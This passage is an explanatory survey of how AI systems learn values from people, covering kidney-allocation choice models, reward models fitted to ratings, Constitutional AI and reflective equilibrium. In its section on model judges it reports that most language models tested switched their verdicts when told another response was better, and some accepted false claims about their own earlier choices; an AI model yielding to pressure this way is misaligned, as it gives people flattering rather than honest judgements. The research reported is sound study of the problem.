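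Some of the same researchers used the method with better data for 412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh that sends donated food to organisations such as food pantries. The voters were a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and employees. Many made up to 100 choices, and the models of individual voters predicted their choices with roughly 90% accuracy.

### What averaging does to a minority

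Suppose 70 of 100 people allocate kidneys only by years of life and 30 only by waiting time, all with equal consistency. If they vote on each pair of patients, the 30 lose whenever the two groups disagree. If a builder averages their weights instead, years of life get 70% of the weight and waiting time gets 30%. When the groups disagree, the patient who has waited longer then wins if their lead in waiting time is more than 7/3 times the other patient's lead in years of life, with each lead measured as a share of its full range. If patients are spread evenly over both ranges, this happens in about 26% of the pairs on which the groups disagree.

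So voting and averaging can produce quite different machines, and the close match in the Moral Machine data must depend partly on how opinions were distributed there. The 30% minority also gets slightly less than 30% of the disputed decisions. In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023), Feffer, Heidari and Lipton analysed averaging in a population of two groups and found that a minority gets less than its share even when everyone answers honestly, and that the shortfall grows as the groups disagree more.

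*Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) addresses this problem with voting rules that aim to give each group influence in proportion to its size over a series of decisions. The paper tests these rules on Moral Machine data, using a model of each country as a voter and choosing among 100 options in each of 100 rounds. It compares them with a single model trained on everyone's choices. Using countries as voters protects countries whose views are in the minority worldwide, but not people who disagree with most of their own country.

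Averaging also gives more influence to people who choose consistently. In these models, more consistent choices produce larger weights, so a person who always follows the same rule moves the average more than one who wavers. This is desirable if the second person was clicking carelessly, but harder to defend if they wavered because they saw merit on both sides.

### Breaking ties between kidney patients

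In a kidney exchange, patients with willing but incompatible donors swap donors. An algorithm looks for the set of swaps that allows the most transplants, and several sets often tie. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Rachel Freedman and her colleagues used the public's choices to break these ties.

With two values each for age, drinking and general health, there were eight possible patients, and 289 people judged all 28 pairs. The researchers gave each type of patient a score, *p*, chosen so that

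probability of choosing A over B = *p*(A) / (*p*(A) + *p*(B))

came as close as possible to the choices. A 30-year-old who rarely drank and had no other major illness scored 1, and a 70-year-old with the same habits and health scored 0.07. The model therefore gives a 93% chance that a randomly chosen participant would pick the younger patient.

Noothigattu's team criticised the researchers for using these scores as the value of giving each patient a kidney. A ratio of 14 to 1 between the scores shows how widely people agreed on who should come first, and nearly everyone might agree that one patient should come only slightly ahead of another. Freedman and colleagues recognised the problem and tested a second set of scores that kept the order of the eight patient types but fell in equal steps from 1 to 0.993. The change made almost no difference to who got a kidney in simulations of five years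 of exchanges.

Using the public's ranking at all greatly changed which patients got a match. The ordinary algorithm matched about 62% of patients of every type, while the one using the ranking matched the most favoured type nearly twice as often as the least favoured. Most of the change affected patients who were hard to match because of their own or their donor's blood type.

The finding about scores is encouraging, since people can often rank things they cannot put numbers on. But it depends on having only eight types of patient and using the scores only to break ties. If age could take any value, the ranking itself would depend on how much people weigh age against other traits. A builder would have to know, for example, whether a light drinker of 52 comes before a heavy drinker of 45.

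### Who chooses the attributes

The method doesn't ask people for weights, but someone still has to decide which attributes the cases describe. Freedman's team asked 100 people to name four attributes that a kidney policy morally ought to take into account and four that it ought not to.

| Attribute | Ought to count | Ought not to count |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 80 | 10 |
| Health-related behaviour, such as drinking | 53 | 5 |
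| General health | 44 | 9 |
| Dependents | 18 | 5 |
| Criminal record | 9 | 4 |

The researchers used the top three attributes. They had mentioned age as an example in the question, which probably raised its count. They also suspected that more people would have approved of using criminal records if asked about them directly. In the kidney interviews, where the interviewers could prompt people with a list, at least 12 of 20 people thought dependents were relevant. An open question elicits the attributes that come to mind, so it can miss others that people would accept if they saw them on a list. With either method, the builder relies on what people say about their own judgements or about what ought to guide them.

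The choice of attributes also affects what the fitted weights mean. Freedman's participants saw patients' ages but not how many years each would gain from a transplant. Some may have chosen the 30-year-old because they thought the young deserve priority, and others because they assumed a young patient would live longer with the kidney. Eight of the 20 interviewees said they used age in this second way. A model that includes age but not years gained combines both reasons in one weight, so it would still favour the young even when a doctor knew that the older patient had more to gain.

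Freedman's team deliberately left out patients' race, because most people thought it unacceptable to use and a model might have learned to use it. They accept that subtler bias could remain, because a model can use a forbidden attribute indirectly, through others that correlate with it.

### What twenty people said about their rules

The builder must also choose the form of the model. A builder who uses a weighted sum assumes that every extra year of waiting counts the same and that no attribute changes the importance of another. Keswani and colleagues asked their 20 interviewees to explain their choices, partly to find out whether such assumptions were safe.

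Ten of the 20 described using thresholds or otherwise treating an attribute non-linearly. Some looked only at whether a patient had any dependents, and some ignored differences they considered small. One chose by years of life, ignoring a two-year difference in waiting because the gap in years of life was five. Another said that waiting mattered more to them in one pair than in the previous one because the patients were closer on everything else.

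Four participants changed their minds during the interview about whether an attribute was relevant. One had said that how many hours a patient could work after the transplant should not matter, then found themselves considering it as a sign of quality of life. Six were unsure of their judgements, and several wanted more information about the patients, which they said might change their answers. People who lack a fact may also assume different things about it at different times, which would make their answers look inconsistent. The interviewers had chosen two of the three pairs because earlier participants often changed their answers to them, so people are probably surer about most other pairs.

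This evidence against simple models is also self-reported. The ten people who described thresholds may not all have used them, and others may have used thresholds without mentioning them. Keswani and colleagues acknowledge that they could not detect differences between what people said and what influenced them, and three choices per person are far too few to fit a rule. In the studies of homes and films, most people did not correctly name their method. The interviews are more useful for finding rules to test than for estimating how common each rule is.

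### Models that follow the reported steps

Cousins and colleagues, who include most of the interview team, built a model that could represent some of these rules. Like their formula for the two kidney patients, the model converts each attribute into points, then compares the totals. They derived this structure from conditions on how a person's choice probabilities relate to one another.

1. Swapping the patients' positions makes no difference. If the chance of choosing A over B is 70%, the chance of choosing B over A is 30%.
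2. The chance of choosing A over C follows from the chances of choosing A over B and B over C. With the logistic curve, the odds multiply. If the two chances are 70% and 80%, the odds are 7 to 3 and 4 to 1, which gives 28 to 3, or about 90%.
3. For any patient and any probability between 0 and 1, there could be another patient against whom the first would be chosen with exactly that probability. This is a technical condition that rules out gaps.
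4. The effect of changing two attributes follows from the effects of changing each one separately.

The first three conditions imply that every patient has a single score, and that the choice between two patients depends only on the difference between their scores. The fourth splits the score into separate functions, one for each attribute, and each function may be a line, a curve or a step. Cousins and colleagues also allow a weaker version of the fourth condition, in which one attribute can change the functions for the others. For example, years of life might then count only for patients without dependents.

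The researchers fitted the model separately for each person, giving every value of every attribute its own points, such as one number for no dependents, another for one and another for two. A computer adjusted the points to predict the person's choices as well as possible. The points for each attribute had to keep rising or keep falling, and a penalty discouraged large differences between the sets of points used for, say, patients with and without dependents. The researchers tried each attribute as the one that changes the points for the others, and kept whichever worked best on choices they had set aside. They trained on 70% of each person's choices, tested on the rest, and repeated this with 20 random splits.

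The real choices came from the two studies in which people judged kidney patients over two weeks. The researchers also simulated five people who used rules like those in the interviews. One simulated person gave, with some random error, a point to the patient with more life to gain, a point to anyone with dependents and a point to anyone who had waited more than six years.

| Model | First study, 15 people | Second study, 40 people | Five simulated people |
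|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum (logistic) | 90% | 89% | 85% |
| Separate smooth curve for each attribute | 87% | 84% | 88% |
| Decision tree | 83% | 79% | 82% |
| Small neural network | 89% | 86% | 87% |
| Cousins and colleagues' model | 90% | 90% | 89% |

The new model predicted real people's choices about as well as a weighted sum did. It did better than the weighted sum on simulated people, but the researchers had programmed most of them to use the kinds of rule that the model can represent. The simulated result shows that the method can recover thresholds where they exist, but not that real people use them.

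The new model had little chance to do better on the real data. In the first study, each attribute had only three values, such as 0, 1 or 2 dependents. The model could learn that the step from 0 to 1 mattered more than the step from 1 to 2, but it could not learn a threshold at six years of waiting.

The model's main advantage is that people can read it. For one participant in the first study, it showed that having any dependents mattered much more than having a second one, that past crimes hardly mattered, and that years of life counted only for patients without dependents. A weighted sum had missed the first and last of these patterns. But the weighted sum's accuracy for this person was 76%, against 78% for the new model, and both figures varied by about 4 or 5 points between splits, so the difference is weak evidence that the person thought the way the new model describes. Nobody has yet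 shown participants these models and asked whether they recognise themselves, and Cousins and colleagues say such studies are still needed.

The model cannot represent some of the reported rules. It converts each patient's attributes into points without using the other patient's attributes, so it cannot express "ignore waiting if the two are within two years of each other". It also cannot express the rule of choosing the patient who is ahead on more attributes, because that rule can favour one patient over a second, the second over a third, and the third over the first. Suppose patients score as follows, with higher figures better.

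| Patient | Years of life | Years waited | Dependents |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 1 | 3 | 2 |

If A is ahead of B on two of three attributes, B is ahead of C on two, and C is ahead of A on two, someone who picks the option that is ahead on more attributes will choose A over B, B over C and C over A. No set of scores for the three options can reproduce those choices. The new model beat its rivals for every simulated person except one, who used this rule.

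Cousins and colleagues accept that people sometimes violate the paper's conditions, which may describe how people would ideally like to decide. They ask whether a machine that follows the conditions would match people's real reasoning or a tidier version of it. Someone shown the circle above might well want to be corrected, but the builder would then have to decide which of that person's habits are mistakes, instead of just copying the person.

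### A value or a mistake

Suppose someone always gives a donor kidney to the younger of two patients. They may think older people have already had their share of life, or they may want to treat all ages equally and favour the young without realising it. A builder who wants to respect that person's values should keep the weight on age in the first case and remove it in the second, but can't tell from the choices alone which case applies.

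Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (2018) how general this problem is. They describe behaviour as the result of a planner applied to a reward:

behaviour = planner(reward)

The reward is what the person wants, and the planner is how they turn wants into actions, including any biases. An observer sees only the behaviour, which many combinations of reward and planner could produce.

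| Reward | Planner |
|---|---|
| Kidneys go to younger patients | Chooses whatever best achieves this |
| Kidneys go where they add the most years of life | Uses age as a shortcut, even when the years are given |
| Age plays no part | Leans towards the younger patient without noticing |
| Kidneys go to older patients | Always does the opposite of what would achieve this |
| Nothing matters | Picks the younger patient by fixed habit |

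Armstrong and Mindermann proved that the usual scientific preference for the simplest explanation doesn't rule out the last two rows, absurd as they look. They measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and reward together. Since the two together reproduce the behaviour, this program can't be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour. The absurd combinations come very close to that minimum. One needs only a description of what the person does, plus a few instructions to ignore the reward and do it. Another labels everything the person does as what they want, and a third reverses both the wants and the planner. A realistic account would also have to specify where the person falls short of their own values, so it is probably longer, and a preference for simplicity would then tend to select the wrong combination.

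More choices of the same kind can't solve the problem, because every combination in the table predicts all of them. Better cases can rule out some explanations. If the person chooses the younger patient even when the older one would gain more years, they are not carefully maximising years of life. But they could still be using age as a careless shortcut for years of life, so this choice doesn't rule out the second row.

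This matters when a machine is supposed to act on people's values without copying their mistakes, and much less when it only has to predict their choices. If the machine had to choose between a 30-year-old patient who would gain 5 years of life and a 60-year-old who would gain 15, it would choose the younger patient under the first reward and the older under the second.

The standard models assume an answer to the question. A logistic model treats errors as random and most common when the options are close, so it counts anything a person does consistently as a value, even a consistent bias. A larger dataset only reduces the model's uncertainty. Cousins and colleagues' model makes the same assumption about errors when it uses the logistic curve, even if it captures the person's thresholds well.

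People can work out each other's values every day because, according to Armstrong and Mindermann, they share assumptions about what counts as a mistake, such as that a choice someone regrets was probably a mistake. No amount of observed behaviour can establish these assumptions, so a builder has to put them in. Asking the person who favours younger patients whether age should count doesn't remove this need, because the reply is more behaviour and could be sincere, mistaken, or an attempt to sound fair. It becomes evidence about values only if the builder assumes that people's statements about their own values are usually right. That assumption is modest in many cases, and much weaker than assuming that people can state their weights. But it is still an assumption about self-knowledge, and fitting a rule to choices was supposed to make such assumptions unnecessary.

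Three of the kidney interviewees hoped that a machine would be more objective than they were, because they suspected themselves of bias. Being a parent, for example, might lead such a person to give weight to a patient's dependents. A model fitted to that person's choices would include this weight, and the choices would not show that the person wanted it removed.

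## Written principles and human ratings in language models

The modeller describes a kidney patient by a short list of attributes, but nobody could list in advance everything that might make one language model response better than another. Developers therefore collect people's judgements of whole responses, or write general principles and train the model to follow them, and many do both.

### From comparisons to a reward model

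In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a rater reads a prompt and two responses and picks the better one. Developers then fit a reward model to many such comparisons. As Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) explain in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, they usually assume the Bradley–Terry formula, which two statisticians published in 1952:

probability that a rater prefers response A to response B = σ( *r*(A) − *r*(B) )

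Here *r* is the reward model's score for a response to that prompt, and σ is the same S-shaped curve as in the kidney models. If A scores 3 and B scores 2, the formula gives a 73% chance that a rater picks A. Scores of 8 and 7 give the same chance, because only the difference matters. Training adjusts the scores until the formula gives high probabilities to the choices raters made. Developers then train the language model to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour.

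The reward model is a neural network that takes the whole text as input, so nobody has to choose the attributes. For the same reason, the model can learn from any feature that predicts the ratings, including features the raters did not know had influenced them.

The formula assumes that each response has a single level of quality and that raters perceive it with random error, which matters most when two responses are close in quality. According to *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), developers also treat raters, wordings and settings as interchangeable, so they consider one rating per pair enough. Suppose 70% of raters prefer A because they like detail, and 30% prefer B because they like brevity. The formula gives a score difference of 0.85, the same as if all the raters thought A slightly better but wavered and chose B 30% of the time.

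The response people prefer can depend on how they are asked to judge it. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) describes cases in which people favoured one response when they compared two, but gave the other a higher score when they rated each separately. They explained their comparisons by pointing out contrasts, such as one response being "a bit unnatural", but explained their scores mostly by saying why each response was good. The inconsistency resembles the one between choosing bets and pricing them.

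Raters may also receive little guidance on what "better" means. Anthropic researchers, quoted by Buyl and colleagues, said that for one widely used dataset they largely let raters "use their own intuitions" about helpfulness and harmfulness. OpenAI chose its raters partly by how well they agreed with its researchers.

### From written principles to training

Anthropic researchers introduced Constitutional AI in 2022 to replace human ratings of harmlessness with a list of principles. The model first criticises and revises its own responses using a principle, and developers train it on the revisions. Next, a model compares pairs of responses according to a principle, and developers use its verdicts in place of human ratings. Buyl and colleagues quote Anthropic as saying that the model draws one principle for each of these steps rather than looking at all of them. The list therefore did not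 need an order of priority, but it also did not settle what should happen when two principles conflict.

In the constitution it published in January 2026, Anthropic says it generally prefers cultivating good judgement in the model to giving it strict rules. It grants that rules are more predictable, make violations easier to spot, and make the model harder to manipulate. But it argues that rules cannot cover every situation, and that following them rigidly can do harm where they no longer serve their purpose. Anthropic keeps a few absolute prohibitions for cases where a mistake would do great harm, such as helping to make weapons that could kill large numbers of people.

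OpenAI's Model Spec, in the versions published in 2025, relies more on an explicit structure. It ranks instructions by source, with OpenAI's rules first, then instructions from developers who build on the model, then users' instructions. Defaults that developers and users can change rank below all of these. OpenAI says it keeps the fixed rules few because very different people will use the technology, so it should impose only the rules it thinks are necessary for all of them.

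People who write a rule for a model must know when they would want it to apply. If they rely on the model's judgement instead, they need only describe what they care about, which may be the best anyone can do if moral judgement cannot be codified. But much of the decision then depends on what the model has learned from other sources about the meaning of words such as "harm".

### Raters who defended the response they had rejected

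The choice-blindness experiments showed that people often fail to notice when someone swaps a photograph they have chosen for another. Wu tested whether the same happens with ratings of AI responses. Fifty people recruited through Prolific each compared 20 pairs of short responses from a public Anthropic dataset. After ten of the comparisons, a new page displayed a response and asked them to justify choosing it. Four of these pages showed the response they had rejected, under a heading that said they had selected it.

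Participants reported only 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 reported none. Their justifications for swapped responses were about as long as their other justifications and took about as much time to write.

Wu sorted the justifications by content. Some referred to the response on the page, some to the response the person had originally picked, and some were too vague to trace to either. One participant chose a response that explained why people associate Lucifer, the "morning star", with the planet Venus. The page then showed a response saying that Lucifer is itself a planet, and the participant praised its "specific and accurate information". Justifications that matched the original choice suggest that some people remembered their reasons even though they did not report the swap.

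This sorting is uncertain because language models did most of it and a second round of checks changed 13 classifications. The 91% may also overstate how much people missed. Participants counted as noticing a swap only if they wrote that the response was not the one they had selected; criticising it was not enough. Nine people who had reported nothing at the time described the swaps in a questionnaire afterwards, bringing the number who showed some awareness to 20 of the 50.

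The study is a preprint by one author, with few participants. Its margin of error, from 86% to 94%, matches the standard formula for 200 independent trials, but each person contributed four trials, so the real uncertainty is probably larger. The page showed the response without its original label or the other response, so participants had to remember an unfamiliar text they had just read. Many of the pairs may also have been close, since participants agreed with the dataset's existing ratings only 56% of the time.

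More importantly, as with the photographs, an unnoticed swap does not show that the original choice was wrong. People rated the responses before the swap, with both in view. Wu argues that raters who notice a swap but say nothing would still corrupt the training data, but that would be true only if the platform recorded the swapped response as their choice, which an ordinary platform has no reason to do. To estimate how many ratings are unreliable, researchers would need to repeat pairs, as the kidney studies did. Wu's experiment is better evidence that asking raters for their reasons is a poor way to check their ratings.

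### Model judges and corrupted labels

Developers could replace human raters with language models, so Wu also tested 15 models from eight providers, most or all of them released in 2024 or 2025. Each model compared 200 pairs of responses and explained its choices. Wu then calmly but falsely told the model that it had chosen the other response and asked it to elaborate. Nine models accepted the false statement at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it between 4% and 33% of the time.

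This was an easier test than the human one, because the model's earlier answer was still in the text it was processing. When Wu had the models give a choice without an explanation, four accepted the false statement significantly more often. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 52%, but six models still rejected the false statement almost every time.

Most models changed their choices much more readily when someone disagreed with them. Wu told them correctly which response they had chosen, but added that the other was much better and that they should reconsider. Among the 13 models that were given this test correctly, the median switching rate was 91%. A developer who replaces human raters with models may therefore avoid the raters' forgetfulness but get verdicts that depend on whether anyone objects.

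In a third experiment, Wu trained reward models on about 160,000 comparisons after swapping some of the ratings at random. Swapping 16% of the ratings halved the average score difference between chosen and rejected responses in a small reward model, while a larger model required 33%. Accuracy, meaning how often the model scored the chosen response higher, hardly changed when few ratings were swapped. It fell by only 0.9 percentage points in the small model when 10% were swapped, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have seen little wrong.

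The Bradley–Terry formula predicts this pattern. Suppose 90% of raters prefer A to B, which corresponds to a score difference of 2.2. Swapping 20% of the ratings at random lowers A's share to 74% and the difference to about 1.05, but A still scores higher. Random errors mostly make the reward model less certain, as long as they affect fewer than half of the ratings and there is enough data.

Errors that follow a pattern can do more damage. When Wu reversed the ratings for the 30% of pairs with the smallest score differences, the signal almost disappeared, but when Wu reversed the 30% with the largest differences, most of it remained. Wu takes this as a warning, because people may be most easily misled about close pairs. But a rater who cannot decide between two responses will choose more or less at random, whereas Wu reversed every close rating. The experiment also does not show how many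 ratings people get wrong, because Wu generated all the errors by computer.

Wu then used the corrupted reward models to pick the best of up to 64 responses. With half of the ratings swapped, the reward model trained on the original ratings scored the picks no higher than random ones, but the corrupted model's own scores for its picks kept rising as the number of responses grew. This is an extreme case, because swapping half of the ratings leaves no information in them, but it shows that one cannot tell from a reward model's own scores whether its training data were any good.

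### What ratings reward besides what raters are asked about

Unlike random errors, influences that most raters share do not cancel out. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, looked for such influences in PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023. Its 1,396 participants scored how important seven attributes of AI responses, such as being factual or creative, were to them. They then held about six conversations each and rated up to four responses to each opening prompt on a scale from 1 to 100.

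The researchers measured 12 features of the text, including five that the survey had not asked about. The table shows the change in rating associated with an increase of one standard deviation in each feature, with the other features held constant. One standard deviation is roughly the typical difference between responses to the same prompt.

| Feature of the response | Did the survey ask about something similar? | Change in rating |
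|---|---|---|
| Length | No | +5.56 |
| Relevance to the prompt | Yes | +3.69 |
| Lists and headings | No | +1.93 |
| Coherence | Yes | +1.58 |
| Phrases expressing caution | Yes | +0.05 |
| Refusals and AI disclaimers | No | −2.14 |

Length had the strongest association with the ratings, but the 12 features together explained only a modest part of them. The model that wrote a response and the response's position on the page explained about 20% of the variation in ratings within conversations, and adding all 12 features raised this to 26%.

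The association also does not prove that raters were biased towards length, because longer responses may contain more useful information, and participants did perceive them as more factual. Telling whether people value length or mistake it for substance is the same problem as separating a person's values from their errors in the kidney choices. To separate the two, an experimenter would have to vary length while keeping the information constant.

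Other datasets show a smaller difference. In *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), the responses that people chose averaged 956 characters and the ones they rejected 940, and length alone could not distinguish them. But training can enlarge a slight bias, according to research reviewed in *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026). Reward models may also have biases of their own. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that they favoured jargon and vague statements much more than people did, though their preference for structured text was closer to people's.

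Chen and colleagues also tested whether people rewarded the attributes they had said were important. People who gave an attribute a higher priority did not clearly reward the text feature used to measure it, such as varied vocabulary for creativity. But they did give relatively higher ratings to models that other participants had perceived as strong on the attribute. Much of the apparent gap between what people said and what they rewarded may therefore come from poor measures, since a response can use many different words without being creative.

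People's specific comments revealed more about how they rated length than their general priorities did. People who asked for shorter answers in some conversations rewarded length less in others, even when the researchers counted only requests made before the rating. The software that searched the comments found only about a fifth of such requests, but the pattern still appeared. A developer who wants to know how long answers should be would do better to ask people about length than about helpfulness.

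Even so, comments barely helped to predict individual choices. A model that ignored differences between people ordered 65.8% of pairs correctly, and adding each person's comments improved this by 0.13 percentage points. The researchers found evidence of stable individual tastes, especially in length, but six conversations were too few to estimate one person's weights, for which Morris and colleagues needed about 100 choices per person.

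### Principles inferred from ratings

Researchers have tried to derive readable principles from ratings. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) call this task *Inverse Constitutional AI*, because it involves starting from the ratings and finding a constitution that would produce them.

1. A language model reads pairs of responses and the raters' choices, and proposes principles that could explain each choice, such as "select the more polite output".
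2. Software groups similar principles and keeps one at random from each group.
3. A language model applies each remaining principle to the pairs, voting for one response or marking the principle as irrelevant.
4. The researchers keep the principles whose votes best match the ratings, and drop those that apply to fewer than about 10% of pairs.

To test the list of principles, the researchers give it to a language model and ask the model to predict the ratings. On one dataset, GPT-4o predicted new ratings about as well with the principles as without them. This was a weak test of the principles, because the model already tended to agree with people. The researchers therefore reversed all the ratings and ran the method again. Principles inferred from the reversed ratings raised GPT-4o's agreement with those ratings from 27% to 66%. In a larger test, agreement rose from 34% to 61%. The principles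 therefore contained information about the ratings that the model would not have supplied itself.

Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, tested the method on three datasets with six language models. They also tried an improved version that discards weak principles early and rewrites mediocre ones using examples where they fail. For each list of principles, they compared several ways of turning it into a verdict.

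| How the principles are combined | Original method | Improved method |
|---|---|---|
| A language model reads the list and decides | 64.5% | 65.5% |
| Each principle gets one vote | 60.7% | 64.6% |
| The most accurate principle that applies decides | 60.1% | 62.5% |

These figures are the shares of held-back ratings that the lists reproduced, and guessing would give 50%. Perfect accuracy is unrealistic because raters disagree. Still, Chen and colleagues' model reached a similar figure on PRISM using simple text measures and the identity of the model that wrote each response. The comparison is rough, since Clifford and colleagues averaged over other datasets too, but it suggests that a list of readable principles predicts the ratings no better than some crude features do.

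Findeis and colleagues accept that they cannot show whether raters used the inferred principles, and that several lists of principles may fit the same ratings. Few raters would endorse some of the inferred principles, such as choosing the response that "is overly lengthy and lacks brevity". That principle matched 57% of the ratings it applied to in one dataset and 58% in PRISM. A principle favouring numbered lists matched 72% of the ratings it applied to in PRISM.

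Evidence that raters prefer assertive responses is mixed. A principle favouring a definitive stance without nuance matched 57% of the relevant ratings in one dataset but 49% in PRISM. In a 2024 study cited by Chen and colleagues, Hosking and colleagues found that raters judged assertive responses to be more factual than they were. A list of principles inferred from ratings cannot show whether raters favour assertive responses because they like confidence or because they overestimate how accurate the responses are.

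Neither team asked raters whether they recognised the principles as their own. Researchers could do so by adapting the test in which students picked their own job-offer rule from a table. Each rater would see several lists of principles, one of them inferred from that rater's own choices. Researchers would need many more ratings per person than most datasets contain.

Buyl and colleagues worked in the other direction, starting with 21 principles and testing whether human ratings followed them. When at least one principle favoured a response and none opposed it, raters still chose the other response in 29% of pairs in an Anthropic dataset and 14% in a dataset from Peking University. It is too strong to call these ratings arbitrary, as Buyl and colleagues do. The principles came from a separate project, so the raters had not agreed to apply them and may have had good reasons that were not on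 the list. Buyl and colleagues also used GPT-4o to judge which response each principle favoured, and some of those judgements may have been wrong.

### Agreement on what a principle requires

The advantage of a written principle is that people can object to it before a machine uses it, as many objected to the influence of physical contact once they noticed it. They could find such an influence in a reward model only if they already suspected it. But a list of principles usually names attributes without saying how much weight each should get. Clifford and colleagues compared the verdicts of a language model that read a list with those of a simple vote among the same principles. The two agreed on only 73% of pairs, or 78% with the improved lists.

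Different language models also disagreed about how to apply individual principles. When two models both judged a principle relevant, they agreed on which response it favoured about 73% of the time. When the same model judged the same cases twice, it gave the same answer about 81% of the time, so much of the disagreement came from inconsistency within each model. The rest suggests that models interpret the same wording differently.

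Longer documents have the same problem. For *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated requests that force a choice between two values. In one, a user asks for a paragraph promising a company's board that moving to the cloud will definitely halve certain costs, with no caveats. The researchers gave three language models the full text of OpenAI's Model Spec and had them judge whether responses complied with it. Any two of the models agreed about 70% of the time. Agreement among all three was 0.42 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The requests were difficult by design, so agreement on ordinary ones would probably be higher.

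*SpecEval* (2025) appears to show closer agreement. Its judges scored how well models followed guidelines from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and most of their scores were within 0.05 of the judges' average. But these scores are averages over many responses, so two judges can pass the same proportion of responses while disagreeing about which ones should pass.

Disagreement between models can help authors improve a document. Zhang and colleagues found that all five OpenAI models they tested broke the Model Spec in 9.7% of the scenarios where the models' responses differed most, compared with 0.7% where they differed least. If five quite different responses all break the rules, the rules may contradict each other, and the authors can look for the conflict. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) reports that combining detailed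 definitions for each category with panels of models reduced disagreement between models by a factor of up to 57.

The same paper concludes that language models follow written definitions more faithfully than human raters, who substitute their own intuition. If the definitions express exactly what their authors meant, that is a good reason to use models. But a rater who departs from the text may have noticed a case the authors overlooked, just as a doctor may have a good reason to depart from a model of her past decisions. Models that apply the text consistently would repeat the authors' omission every time.

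Clifford's and Zhang's teams measured agreement between models, which does not show whether people understand a principle in the same way. A direct test would give several people one principle and the same pairs of responses, and ask only which response in each pair the principle favours. The people who wrote the principle would also judge the pairs, without seeing the others' answers. If the readers agree with one another but not with the writers, the wording is clear but does not mean what its writers intended.

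## When a stated rule and a person's choices disagree

The person in the earlier worked comparison said that years of life and waiting counted equally, but chose as if years of life had three times the weight. When patient A would gain 6 more years of life and patient B had waited 5 years longer, the fitted rule favoured A and the stated rule favoured B. A builder could not decide which rule the machine should follow just by measuring both more accurately.

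When a person's choices conflict with their stated principles, one position is that the choices are authoritative, and another is that the principles are. A third is that neither is authoritative until the person has adjusted each to fit the other.

### The case for following choices

Economists have traditionally trusted choices more than words. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) explain in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that rational choice theory holds that people reveal their preferences by choosing, and that many machine-learning methods assume the same. Saying that waiting matters as much as life is easy and sounds fair. Choosing between two patients forces a person to trade one consideration against the other, so the choices imply a trade-off rate even when the person can't state one. People's accounts of their decisions also leave out influences they overlooked and include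 reasons they made up afterwards.

This argument suits markets better than surveys. A shopper who picks the more expensive coat has to pay for it, but a survey participant who clicks on patient A loses nothing, so they have about as little at stake as when they state a preference. Choices also contain mistakes, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that it is impossible to separate mistakes from values using choices alone.

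Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest a partial remedy: assuming that people make good use of limited time and attention. Such a model could treat some habits as ways to save effort instead of as values, and would give a decision more weight if the person had thought about it longer. That extra weight may be a mistake if long deliberation shows only that a case was hard. In the larger kidney study of repeated choices, Keswani and colleagues found that people who took longer over a pair tended to give slightly less stable answers.

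### The case for following principles

A machine fitted to people's choices would keep influences that those people disown, such as physical contact. Principles are also much easier to challenge than a prediction of what survey participants would have clicked. A hospital can tell a patient who lost out which principle it applied, and the patient can dispute that principle.

*A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human-AI Alignment* (2025) defends a version of this position in which people agree on axioms before anyone uses the machine. One axiom is that a person who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. A survey can enforce this axiom by filling in any implied preferences after each answer instead of asking about them. The paper argues that a machine that merely imitated an inconsistent person would copy their oversights instead of serving their interests.

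However, the axiom does not show which answer was the oversight. Take the earlier case of someone who counts the attributes on which each patient is ahead, and so chooses A over B, B over C and C over A. If the survey starts with the first two pairs, it records a preference for A over C, and if it starts with the last two, it records a preference for B over A. The person would have chosen the opposite both times, so the order of the questions determines which of their choices the survey overrides.

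People can also be wrong about their principles. Some seem to have accepted the doctrine of double effect because it explained a reaction that physical contact had helped to cause. Following such a principle would mean treating a rationalisation as authoritative.

### Adjusting principles and judgements to each other

John Rawls described a procedure in which principles and judgements can correct each other. In a 1951 article, he proposed starting from the considered judgements of competent people, meaning judgements they make calmly, with the relevant facts and with nothing to gain, and looking for principles that account for them. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he described going back and forth between the two, revising whichever seems less credible, and called the resulting agreement reflective equilibrium. For the person with the kidney patients, the procedure might go like this:

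1. The person sets aside judgements they made in haste or had a personal stake in.
2. They write a principle that seems to fit the rest, such as "life and waiting count equally".
3. They look for cases in which the principle and their judgement conflict, such as the pair above, where they chose A but the principle favours B.
4. They decide which to revise. They might conclude that B should have got the kidney. Or they might realise that by "equally" they meant single years, not full ranges, which favours A.
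5. They try the revised view on new cases, and repeat the process until conflicts become rare.

*Botender* (2025), which describes a tool for designing chatbots for online communities, notes that the most useful cases often conflict with existing principles or divide the people discussing them. A random sample of kidney patients would contain many easy cases, so it would be a slow way to find such conflicts.

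In 1979 the philosopher Norman Daniels distinguished this narrow form of the method from a wide one, in which people also consider background theories, including some about how society works. For instance, someone who learned that poorer patients join the waiting list later might stop treating time on the list as a fair measure of how long a patient has needed a kidney. *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (2025) applies the wide form to language models.

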